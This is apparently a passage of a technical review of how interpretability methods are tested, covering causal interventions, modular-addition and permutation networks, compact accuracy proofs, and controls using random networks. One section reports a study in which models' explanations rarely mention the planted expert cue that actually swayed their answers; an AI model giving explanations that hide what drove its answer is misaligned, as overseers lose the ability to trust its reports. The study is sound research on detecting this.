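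That calculation depends on the length of the vector. Removing the disconnected part leaves a vector shorter than one unit, and Wu and colleagues used it at that length. Rescaling it to unit length removes the problem, although they say it would make the problem worse. The swap then gives hidden activations of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of $2\times1.6+1.8=5$. The combined direction $v$ also gives 5 after the same treatment, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The test therefore can't distinguish a faithful direction from a dormant one in the toy network, although this doesn't explain the difference between the MLP and the residual stream in GPT-2.

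Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are arbitrary in the toy network, since rotating its hidden layer would let $v$ take the third neuron's place. In GPT-2, a similar rotation would have to mix the MLP's activations with the residual stream. They also consider whether the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the position but normally cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely, because such pairs would have to exist in almost every MLP layer between two communicating components.

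A better objection is that interchange accuracy in the MLP was only 4.2%. Wu and colleagues call this a failure to find any relevant structure, and say that similar searches in the Alpaca model reached about 85%. They also warn that a large percentage fall in logit difference can be trivial. If the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the model still gives the same answer. In GPT-2, however, the average difference starts at about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is a drop of about 1.6, which is far from trivial.

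A component with low interchange accuracy can also still contribute to the answer. When Wu and colleagues tested the heads of layer 8 one at a time, every head scored 0%, including the S-inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. Head 9.9 also scored 0% on its own when they tested it for the right name, and they needed up to 11 heads from layer 9 to match the score of all the layer's heads together. Other evidence shows that these heads matter, even though none of them can change the answer alone.

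In a second example, Makelov and colleagues found directions that made GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so it might represent nothing more general than "give the other prompt's answer". The criticism is fair, but it doesn't apply to the name task, whose test sentences used new names, objects and templates.

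The two groups disagree about the word, but for the name circuit both conclude that the layer-8 MLP carries hardly any information about the name's position and that the residual stream after it does. Wu and colleagues measured an interchange accuracy of 70% in that residual stream. A researcher who claims that a direction represents something should therefore report what happens when the whole component is swapped, and should test the direction on examples that were not used to find it.

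Swaps can also produce activations unlike any that the network normally has. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this with three common methods, including distributed alignment search, even when the outputs changed as intended. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) shows one way to check whether this matters. Patching Gemma 3 at one token position recovered 24.3% of an effect on the model's stated confidence, while patching at the next position recovered −1.4%. The activations stayed equally close to normal at both positions, so general disruption can't explain the difference.

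### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks only for linear directions, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any translation between activations and variables. Geiger and colleagues connect this with an old problem in philosophy. If any mapping from physical states to program states counts as implementing the program, almost any object implements almost any program.

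In the four-number task, a flexible translation can find a variable that the network never computed separately. Suppose a network stores $L$ and the final answer. Since the answer is yes when $L$ and $R$ match, $R$ is true exactly when $L$ and the answer agree. A reversible recoding can therefore describe the network as storing $L$ and $R$.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the translation, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof assumes that:

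- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer
- every layer can be set to activations that produce any desired output
- the network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables

If no two inputs produce the same activations, the activations identify the input completely. A sufficiently flexible translation can then compute what the algorithm would do and map the result to activations that produce that answer. The algorithm's steps can therefore be carried out by the translation rather than by the network.

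Unlike the theorem, the experiments included networks that could not solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as translations and tested Pythia models on the name task. The proposed variable was which of the two names was repeated. Interchange accuracy was close to 100% even in models with random weights. In a small network for the four-number task, it exceeded 80% before any training.

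The choice of translation also changed where variables appeared to be. With linear translations, the comparisons in the trained four-number network were much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, but this difference disappeared with nonlinear translations.

The flexible translations had limits in practice. Interchange accuracy on the name task was low when the test sentences used names absent from training. Accuracy for an algorithm that first copies one of the four inputs stayed at about 50% with every kind of translation, probably because the translations were still too simple. Linear translations followed the 410-million-parameter Pythia model's own performance over the course of training much more closely than the flexible ones did, but they sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may have learned part of the task.

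Given these results, an interchange accuracy score has little value as evidence unless the researcher states what kinds of translation were allowed. Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs also matters, because a translation that has memorised the answers should fail on them. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear translations when there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly, but they have no general rule for how much complexity to allow.

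### Four tests of an attention head's role

Researchers can also test a head's role by moving its whole activation to another prompt, which requires no search for a direction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, compares this with three easier tests:

1. Necessity: removing the head harms performance.
2. Decodability: a simple classifier can identify the task from the head's activation.
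3. Same-prompt repair: restoring the head's normal activation undoes the harm.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: moving the activation into a prompt that asks for something else makes the model do what the original prompt asked.

Quirke tested Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and times, with 25 prompts for each kind of task. For each model and task, Quirke zeroed heads one at a time, looked for those whose removal harmed performance on that task more than on others, and combined the top five.

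In Qwen, removing the top five heads for time arithmetic lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. Restoring the normal activation of the highest-ranked head, 0.0, in the second half of the prompt repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it during the answer repaired only 6%. This might suggest that head 0.0 signals whether to add or subtract.

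To test this, Quirke took the head's activation from an addition prompt, such as "What time is it 3 hours after 4:00?", and moved it into a matching subtraction prompt. This raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But an activation from another subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of that prompt's answer by 1.338, and unrelated answers in the same format also became more likely. Head 0.0 was therefore carrying something broad about the source prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

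Other heads that passed the repair test also failed to transfer a computation:

| Model and task | Head | Share of damage repaired | Change in source answer's log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 | Control rose more |
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 | Wrong direction |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 | Wrong direction |
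| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 | No effect |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 | Control moved similarly |

Being able to decode the task from a head was even weaker evidence of that head's role. A classifier could identify the kind of task from the chosen heads with 76–93% accuracy, but randomly chosen heads from the same layers separated the tasks at least as well, so the information was widely available.

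The need for head 23.12 in Qwen was also less specific to arithmetic than it first appeared. Removing the head lowered the log-probability of right answers more on arithmetic than on other tasks. But when Quirke let the model write its answers, removing the head made 9.2% of answers go wrong on arithmetic and 10.0% on another task.

The transfer experiments cover only part of the study. Quirke ran the full set of controls for about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and some results for individual heads lack confidence intervals. The experiments also don't cover MLPs or larger groups of heads.

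The method also might not have detected a transferable instruction even if one existed. Quirke tried it on cases where success was expected. Adding a function vector to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%, but the same vector never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. In a two-layer model trained to add and subtract, an intervention on the residual stream raised the rate of switching from 4% to 94%, compared with 33% for the best control. This was one of three training runs, and the other two did not form a strong enough signal to test. The main experiments required an attention head in a large model to override an explicit instruction, and neither success involved that.

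Another test in Qwen used expressions such as $(a+b)\times c$. A direction in the residual stream clearly distinguished addition from subtraction inside the brackets, but adding it never made the model give the other operation's answer, in 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and 32 to do the reverse. The true success rate for each switch could still be as high as 10.9%. One of the two switches also barely affected the output, so it was a weak test. Quirke got the same result with $(a+b)+c$.

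Failure to transfer is therefore evidence, though not proof, that these heads don't store a reusable instruction such as "add". It isn't evidence that they have no role, because a head may help the model process a prompt without holding a signal that would make sense in another prompt. A head that copies whatever it attends to doesn't need to store an instruction.

### Changing the donor

Quirke's comparison with a second subtraction prompt is a donor control. The donor is the run that supplies the activation, and the control changes the donor in the respect that the claim is about. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses such controls to study whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer.

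Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions that included a sentence saying an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64–68 percentage points more often, but their explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh then copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved a measure of the explanation by 0.194, but copying from a run whose cue named a different wrong option moved it by 0.189, so the first result does not by itself show that the explanation used the cue.

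Almost all of the effect therefore came from inserting another run's activations, regardless of which option the cue had named. When the prompts were matched for length, the difference between donors was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022. A donor that named an option missing from the question had an effect ten times as large as the real donor's, and this larger effect also had nothing to do with the cue.

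A random direction is often too weak a control for a fitted one. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions to predict which option the cue named. In the strongest case, editing along them affected the explanation clearly more than editing along random directions with similar statistics. But directions fitted the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of the effect with edits of similar size, so most of the effect came from the fitting procedure rather than from information about the cue.

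Eftekharizadeh concludes only that these tests did not establish that the explanations use the cue, since the information could travel by a route the tests did not cover. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed one of the tests, but that result has two other possible explanations. The real and control edits differed in size, and changing the option named by the cue also changed whether the cue agreed with the answer being explained.

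## Analysing weights and proving accuracy bounds in arithmetic networks

Swapping, patching and removal test a language model on only a sample of prompts, so an explanation that passes these tests can still fail on other prompts. In a small network trained only on arithmetic, a researcher can run every possible input and examine every weight, so functional interpretation should be most reliable there. Even so, researchers have revised their account of the best-studied arithmetic networks several times since 2023, although most of the underlying measurements have held up.

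### Addition on a clock

Modular addition means adding two numbers, dividing the sum by a fixed number $p$ and keeping the remainder. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, because $10+3=13$, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Many experiments use the prime $p=59$, which gives $59^2=3{,}481$ possible pairs of inputs.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that had learned this task. They found that it represents each number $a$ as a point on a circle, at the angle $wa$. Here $w=2\pi k/p$, and $k$ is a whole number called the frequency. The network has several such circles with different frequencies. On their account, it adds the two angles using

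$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos wa\,\cos wb-\sin wa\,\sin wb$$

and the matching identity for the sine. The logit of each candidate answer $c$ is then roughly

$$\sum_w \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

which is highest when $c$ is right. Later papers call this the clock algorithm. The table works it out for 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, with frequencies 1 and 5.

| Candidate | Frequency 1 | Frequency 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
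| 1 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The first circle alone ranks the right answer first, but its lead over the best wrong answer is only 0.13. With both circles, the lead is 1.

The identity for adding angles requires the network to multiply a term that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Nanda and colleagues attributed this multiplication to the attention mechanism. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes* that Nanda and colleagues did not explain how the MLP layer produces scores of the right form.

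### The pizza alternative

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks but fixed the attention so that it weighs every position equally. Such a network cannot use attention to multiply, but it can average the two points:

$$\tfrac12(\cos wa+\cos wb,\ \sin wa+\sin wb)=\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

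The average lies at half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite. On the 12-hour clock, 0 and 1 average to a point at 15°, while 6 and 7 average to a point at 195°, although both pairs add up to 1. Doubling the angles gives 30° and 390°, which are the same direction. In this algorithm the MLP layer does the doubling, and each candidate scores

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

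on each circle. Zhong and colleagues named it the pizza because it works with points inside the circle, and the points for each answer fall in a pair of opposite slices.

The extra factor is the length of the average, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. With frequency 1, the right answer scores 0.97 for 6 + 7 but only 0.26 for 10 + 3, although both sums equal 1 and it would score 1 both times with the clock. For 10 + 4, the points are exactly opposite, so their average is the centre of the circle and every candidate scores zero.

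To test for this dependence on $a-b$, Zhong and colleagues grouped all the questions by $a-b$ and measured how much the right answer's logit varied within each group, then divided the average by the variation across all questions. A low result means $a-b$ largely determines the logit. The result was 0.17 for their example with fixed attention and 0.85 for the one with ordinary attention. They also compared how the logits responded to small changes in the representation of each number. If a network averages the two representations first, it should respond identically to changes in either. The similarity was 99% with fixed attention and 33% with ordinary attention.

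Removing circles gave causal evidence. With only one left, the fixed-attention network got 32.8% of answers right, and its accuracy fell to zero for particular values of $a-b$. The ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on $a-b$. On a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. Without the pizza formula for comparison, 75% might have seemed like reasonable support for the clock formula.

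Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained to full accuracy on modular addition met their strict criterion for circular representations. The share was 6–12% among networks with two to four layers. The researchers left the other networks, some of which arrange the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve, for later study. The clock and the pizza therefore explain only the networks with circles, though *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition.

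### How the neurons double an angle

Zhong and colleagues had established that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every input, which doesn't explain how it does so. Yip and colleagues found the explanation in the weights. Each neuron mainly handles one frequency, and its input weights contain an angle $\phi$ of its own. Its output weights contain almost exactly $2\phi$. The neurons' combined output is then close to

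$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. (This leaves out the factor that depends on $a-b$.) Each neuron supplies one value of $\phi$, like one of the rectangles used to estimate the area under a curve. No single neuron doubles an angle, so a description of one neuron in isolation would miss what it contributes. The pattern also held in another 150 transformers.

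Yip and colleagues also explained why the logits of supposed pizza networks are closer to the clock's than the pizza formula predicts. The networks have secondary circles at twice each main frequency, which help with pairs of numbers that the main circle handles badly. A network can therefore average its inputs and still have outputs that depend less on $a-b$ than those of a pure pizza network.

### One remainder algorithm

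McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one replace a calculation with a large modulus by several with smaller ones. For example, one can work out 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from the answer's remainders after division by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The hours with remainder 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those with remainder 1 after division by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both lists, so it is the answer.

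On a 12-hour clock, a neuron with activation $\cos(2\pi\cdot4a/12)$ is positive only for 0, 3, 6 and 9. These numbers all have the same remainder when divided by 3, and such a set is an example of a coset. With frequency 5 instead of 4, the activation is positive for 0, 5, 7, 10 and 2. These numbers are at most two 5-hour steps from 0 in either direction, and the activation is weaker for those two steps away. McCracken and colleagues call this set an approximate coset. They need approximate cosets because a prime modulus such as 59 has no smaller factors, so the exact Chinese remainder theorem cannot break the problem down.

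On their account, a network uses several frequencies, each of which favours an approximate coset containing the answer, and adds up the results. They also prove that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus $n$. If a network uses $m$ random frequencies and

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

then with probability at least $\rho$ the right answer beats every wrong one by more than $\delta m$. For $n=59$, $\rho=0.95$ and $\delta=0.1$, the right-hand side is about 5.2. Six frequencies are therefore enough for a lead of more than 0.6, when the right answer scores 6. In trained networks with learned representations of the numbers, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically.

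Most of this redescribes the earlier accounts at a higher level. McCracken and colleagues treat the clock and the pizza as different implementations of one template, much as two programs can run the same search with different data structures. Their theorem that neurons activate on approximate cosets follows almost directly from the definition, which covers any neuron with a wave-like response, as they acknowledge. The growth in the number of frequencies doesn't favour the remainder account over the clock, because the proof models the network's output with the clock's formula.

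The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. On a 12-hour clock, knowing the hour's remainder after division by 3 leaves four candidates, and a second remainder is needed to choose between them. With a prime modulus, each frequency ranks the right answer first on its own, and the other frequencies only increase its margin. The best evidence for something closer to the theorem comes from a modulus of 66, where networks were more likely to learn frequencies that give exact cosets. But they often learned only one such frequency, along with others that do not give exact cosets.

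Nanda and colleagues had modelled the MLP neurons as responding to products of waves in $a$ and $b$. McCracken and colleagues corrected this, finding that first-layer neurons nearly always receive a simple sum, $\cos(wa+\phi)+\cos(wb+\phi')$. When they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted sums of this kind, networks kept their full accuracy across a wide range of training settings.

### Whether clocks occur at all

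Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group of researchers, made a stronger claim in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, arguing that the clock does not arise in practice, even in networks with ordinary attention. They examined the two kinds of trained network that Zhong and colleagues had made public. The inputs to the neurons of one frequency should lie on a circle, with one point for each answer, if attention has already added the angles, but should fill a disc if attention only averages. In both networks they filled a disc, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation.

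Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also prove that neurons receiving simple sums can produce a disc, or a doughnut-shaped surface if the angles $\phi$ and $\phi'$ vary independently, but never the clock's circle. Across hundreds of trained networks, neurons in both architectures tended to be most active when $a$ and $b$ were close on the circle. This is a form of the dependence on $a-b$ that was supposed to distinguish the pizza from the clock.

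This is good evidence against the claim that attention adds the angles before the MLP layer, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of network are the same. With ordinary attention, some neurons also receive a term that depends on $a+b$, as the clock requires. When Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the earlier test of how the logits respond to each number, the results for the two architectures overlapped but still differed substantially, with a distance of 0.77 on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 1.4. For the positions where neurons were most active, the distance was only 0.02–0.03.

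Much of the disagreement is therefore about what has to match for two networks to use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues explicitly defined the pizza algorithm by its pattern of outputs rather than by the steps that produce it, while the 2025 work compares the networks' first hidden layers. The networks still contain the circles, and their outputs still differ in the way that led to the two names.

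### Matrices or cosets

A second dispute concerns networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a set of objects. Given permutations $x$ and $y$ from the 120 possible for five objects, the network must name the single permutation $xy$ that has the same effect as doing both. Permutations form a group, a set of operations that can be combined and undone, and so do the numbers in modular addition. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the dispute as a reason for auditing interpretability studies.

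In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) used representations, which assign a matrix $\rho(x)$ to each permutation $x$ so that $\rho(x)\rho(y)=\rho(xy)$. They found that each neuron's weights are combinations of the entries of a single representation that cannot be split into smaller ones. They concluded that the network turns $x$ and $y$ into matrices, multiplies them and compares the result with each candidate answer, but they did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices.

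Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) studied the same task and architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. They found that a neuron's weights are nearly constant across certain sets of permutations. One such set might contain the 24 permutations that move object 1 to place 3. If $xy$ is in the set, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it stays inactive. Otherwise it becomes active and favours the permutations outside the set. On this account, the network works by elimination, without multiplying matrices.

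Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) confirmed both observations in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, finding both properties in every network they examined. (This is not the Wu in the dispute over "illusions".) But the two accounts described individual neurons and left out how the neurons work together.

The missing structure is a small set of points that the matrices only shuffle. For five objects, a common set consists of five evenly spaced points in four dimensions, and each of the 120 matrices moves every point to the position of one of the five. A neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, $b$ and $b'$, and all the neurons share a direction $\mathbf a$. Together they give candidate $z$ the score

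$$-\sum_{b,b'} b^{\top}\rho(z)\,b'\;\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[b^{\top}\rho(x)\,\mathbf a-\mathbf a^{\top}\rho(y)\,b'\right]$$

Changing $x$ or $y$ changes which neurons are active. But because the matrices only shuffle the points, the total depends only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, where $x^{-1}$ is the permutation that undoes $x$. When $z$ is the right answer, this combination leaves every object where it was. The pairs in which $b$ and $b'$ are the same point would then lower the right answer's total the most, but their ReLU term is zero. The right answer therefore has the largest total, by the same margin for every $x$ and $y$.

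This account also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learned one of the two four-dimensional basic representations much more often than the other. Wu and colleagues point out that the common one needs a set of only five points, and so at least $5^2=25$ neurons, while the rare one needs ten points, and so at least 100 neurons.

Causal tests had not settled whether Stander and colleagues' coset account was correct. Their interventions on their own networks gave results compatible with it. But when Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network where they knew the account could not hold, the results went in the same direction. A network that works in some other way can therefore pass the same tests.

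### Turning an interpretation into a proof

To compare the accounts more strictly, Wu and colleagues used compact proofs. The method comes from Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. A researcher uses an interpretation to derive a guaranteed minimum for a network's accuracy, with less computation than it would take to run every input. For the permutation networks, the proof has four steps:

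1. Use the interpretation to build an idealised network from the real one's weights, with each neuron doing exactly what the interpretation says.
2. Calculate how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network. Since the lead is the same for every question, running one question is enough.
3. For each question, calculate a limit on how much the real network's logits could reduce that lead.
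4. Count the questions for which the lead is larger than this limit. Their share of all questions is the guaranteed accuracy.

Suppose the idealised lead is 8. If the real network could reduce it by at most 5 on some question, its answer must be right. If the network could reduce it by up to 9, the proof counts the question as wrong, even though the network may well answer it correctly. If 9,000 of the 14,400 questions pass this test, the network's accuracy is at least 62.5%. A bad interpretation can make the guarantee too low to be useful, but it cannot make it false, because step 3 measures the real network against the interpretation.

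Gross and colleagues first tried the method on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The transformers pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to. One proof uses the fact that if this kind of network is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on sequences that mix them. Shorter proofs rely more on the interpretation and use worst-case bounds for whatever it leaves unexplained.

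| Method | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with up to three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Shorter proof | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The shorter proof loses nearly 30 percentage points because the interpretation is only approximately true. Some of the short proofs treat attention as depending only on the size of the number attended to. They gave higher guarantees for networks where this approximation was more accurate, so the guarantee partly measures how faithful the interpretation is.

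### What the failed bounds revealed

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on permutations of five objects. Running every input took 2.20 seconds per network and gave an average accuracy of 100%. Their proof took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because about half the networks had a guarantee close to 100% and about half had 0%. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% accuracy for every network.

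The networks with a guarantee of 0% were also highly accurate, and their neurons had both properties that earlier researchers reported. Wu and colleagues found that many of these networks did not fit the new account. In some, the neurons did not share the direction $\mathbf a$. These networks also had larger weights and higher loss, so training had probably reached a poorer solution. In others, some pairs of points had no neuron. Wu and colleagues suspect that these networks approximate the full sum as pizza networks approximate an integral. In the 55 networks with neither problem, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

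The 100 networks did not all work the same way, but a researcher who looked only at accuracy and individual neurons would have thought they did. The failed proofs showed where the explanation stopped applying. Patching and ablation scores rarely show this as clearly.

An interpretation can be correct even if its guarantee is 0%. The coset account correctly describes the neurons but leaves so much unspecified that a proof assuming the worst case can't guarantee any accuracy. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that turning an informal account into a proof involves choices, and that theirs may have been unnecessarily pessimistic about cosets. A high guarantee is much stronger evidence, but a different explanation could support an equally good proof, since even tiny networks can have many exact explanations.

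### Why language models are harder

A key obstacle to compact proofs is unexplained error. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the matrices that determine attention, each simplification introduced only a small error. But they didn't know how the errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case, in which the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one. This made the guarantee useless. The problem gets worse in deeper networks. If each of ten layers could triple an error in the worst case, the proof would have to allow for an error $3^{10}=59{,}049$ times as large, even if the errors mostly cancel in practice. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why they cancel.

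The proofs for permutations also rely on a symmetry that makes every question equivalent, and nothing similar holds for ordinary text. A proof needs exact definitions of a right answer and of the inputs it covers. These are easy to give for arithmetic and possible for a narrow task, such as choosing between two names in a fixed set of sentences, but they don't exist for most of what people ask language models to do.

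Yip and colleagues moved towards larger networks by analysing an MLP layer, which the networks of Gross and colleagues lacked. They derived a useful limit on the layer's error in time proportional to its number of parameters, without running every input. In 2025, McCracken and colleagues extended the analysis of modular addition to networks with up to four layers. To test whether the description fits those networks, they replaced neurons with fitted waves and measured accuracy, which provides evidence but not a guarantee. Gross and colleagues suggest that larger models may require a weaker guarantee that assumes unexplained errors combine in a typical way rather than the worst possible way.

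## Checks on random networks and networks with known mechanisms

A compact proof can guarantee an interpretation of a small arithmetic network, but nobody has such a proof for a language model. Researchers can still test the methods that produce interpretations. They can check whether a method finds no learned mechanism in a network that has learned nothing, or whether it finds the right mechanism in a network whose mechanism they already know.

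### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) and randomised everything else. The third version was the model before training. As a further control, they fed the trained model noise by giving each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

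For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from the texts that activated them most, then used only the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. In the smallest models, the descriptions scored lower for random networks than for trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations of the random networks about as well as those of the trained one.

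A random network still treats each token consistently, which may be enough for an SAE. Suppose the input is $x = Dz$, where $z$ is a list of mostly zeros showing which concepts are present and the columns of $D$ are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z$$

which has the same sparse list $z$ and only changes the directions. Real networks also have nonlinear layers. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random layers sometimes made their inputs look even sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

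Many features of the random networks responded to a single token. One fired on "Stark" in both "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and Llama described it as responding to nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The activations were real, but the description gave the feature a role that the network had never learned.

To measure how specific features were, the researchers calculated

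$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $i$. A feature that responds to one token scores 0, and one that responds equally to eight scores $\log 8\approx2.1$. In trained networks the average rose in later layers, while in random ones it stayed low. Only trained networks had features that were spread over many tokens and also matched their descriptions well.

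Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned computation, but they accept that some features of trained models clearly reflect learned computation. They also cite earlier work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

### The dead salmon test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With 1,000 spots and a threshold of 5%, about 50 would pass by chance.

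In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues argue that interpretability findings need testing against explicit alternatives, such as a random network of the same design. A researcher applies the method to the real network, repeats it on $B$ randomised copies, and calculates

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\text{number of copies that score at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 100 copies, the result is about 0.01 if none of them matches the real network and 0.10 if nine do.

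Probes are simple classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but they did not do significantly better in any layer than probes trained on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. Probes for parts of speech did better than those on the random copies only in the middle layers.

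A probe for the latitude and longitude of places in Pythia-160M passed. For this test, the copies kept the trained embeddings, which already accounted for about 45% of the variation in coordinates. This figure fell to about 38% by the last of the random layers but rose slightly through the trained layers. The later layers therefore add some information about location, though much of the information the probe uses was already in the embeddings.

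What a pass shows depends on the comparison used. A copy with random embeddings tests whether training matters, while a random copy that keeps the trained embeddings tests whether the later layers add anything. Researchers can also shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the random-network test a low bar, because several incompatible explanations of a trained network could all pass it. Some methods fail even this test. For example, flexible nonlinear maps found the name task's variables in untrained networks. Failing the test doesn't show that the information is absent, however. BERT's other layers do contain information about parts of speech, but a probe's success there is no evidence that those layers computed it.

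### A microprocessor as a test case

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and the Atari games console that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed transistors one at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 stopped none. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a researcher who didn't know the chip might have concluded that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor". That would have been wrong, even though the game did need the transistor,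 because transistors form general parts such as adders, which any game can use.

Recording the transistors' activity was misleading too. A few transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the last pixel displayed, although Jonas and Kording knew that none of the five they examined was directly related to brightness. When they tested which regions' activity helped to predict activity elsewhere, they correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (which stores intermediate results), but in Pitfall they missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. They also summarised all the transistors' activity and found patterns that matched the chip's clock and its read-write signal. These are real signals, but finding them doesn't explain how the chip processes an instruction.

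The failure is partly due to the choice of behaviour. Starting a game uses many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. Interpretability researchers can often study a similarly narrow behaviour, such as the name task. They can also use interchange interventions, which this study didn't test. The result is therefore stronger evidence against inferring a component's role from removal or recording alone than against current methods in general.

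### Networks with a planted circuit

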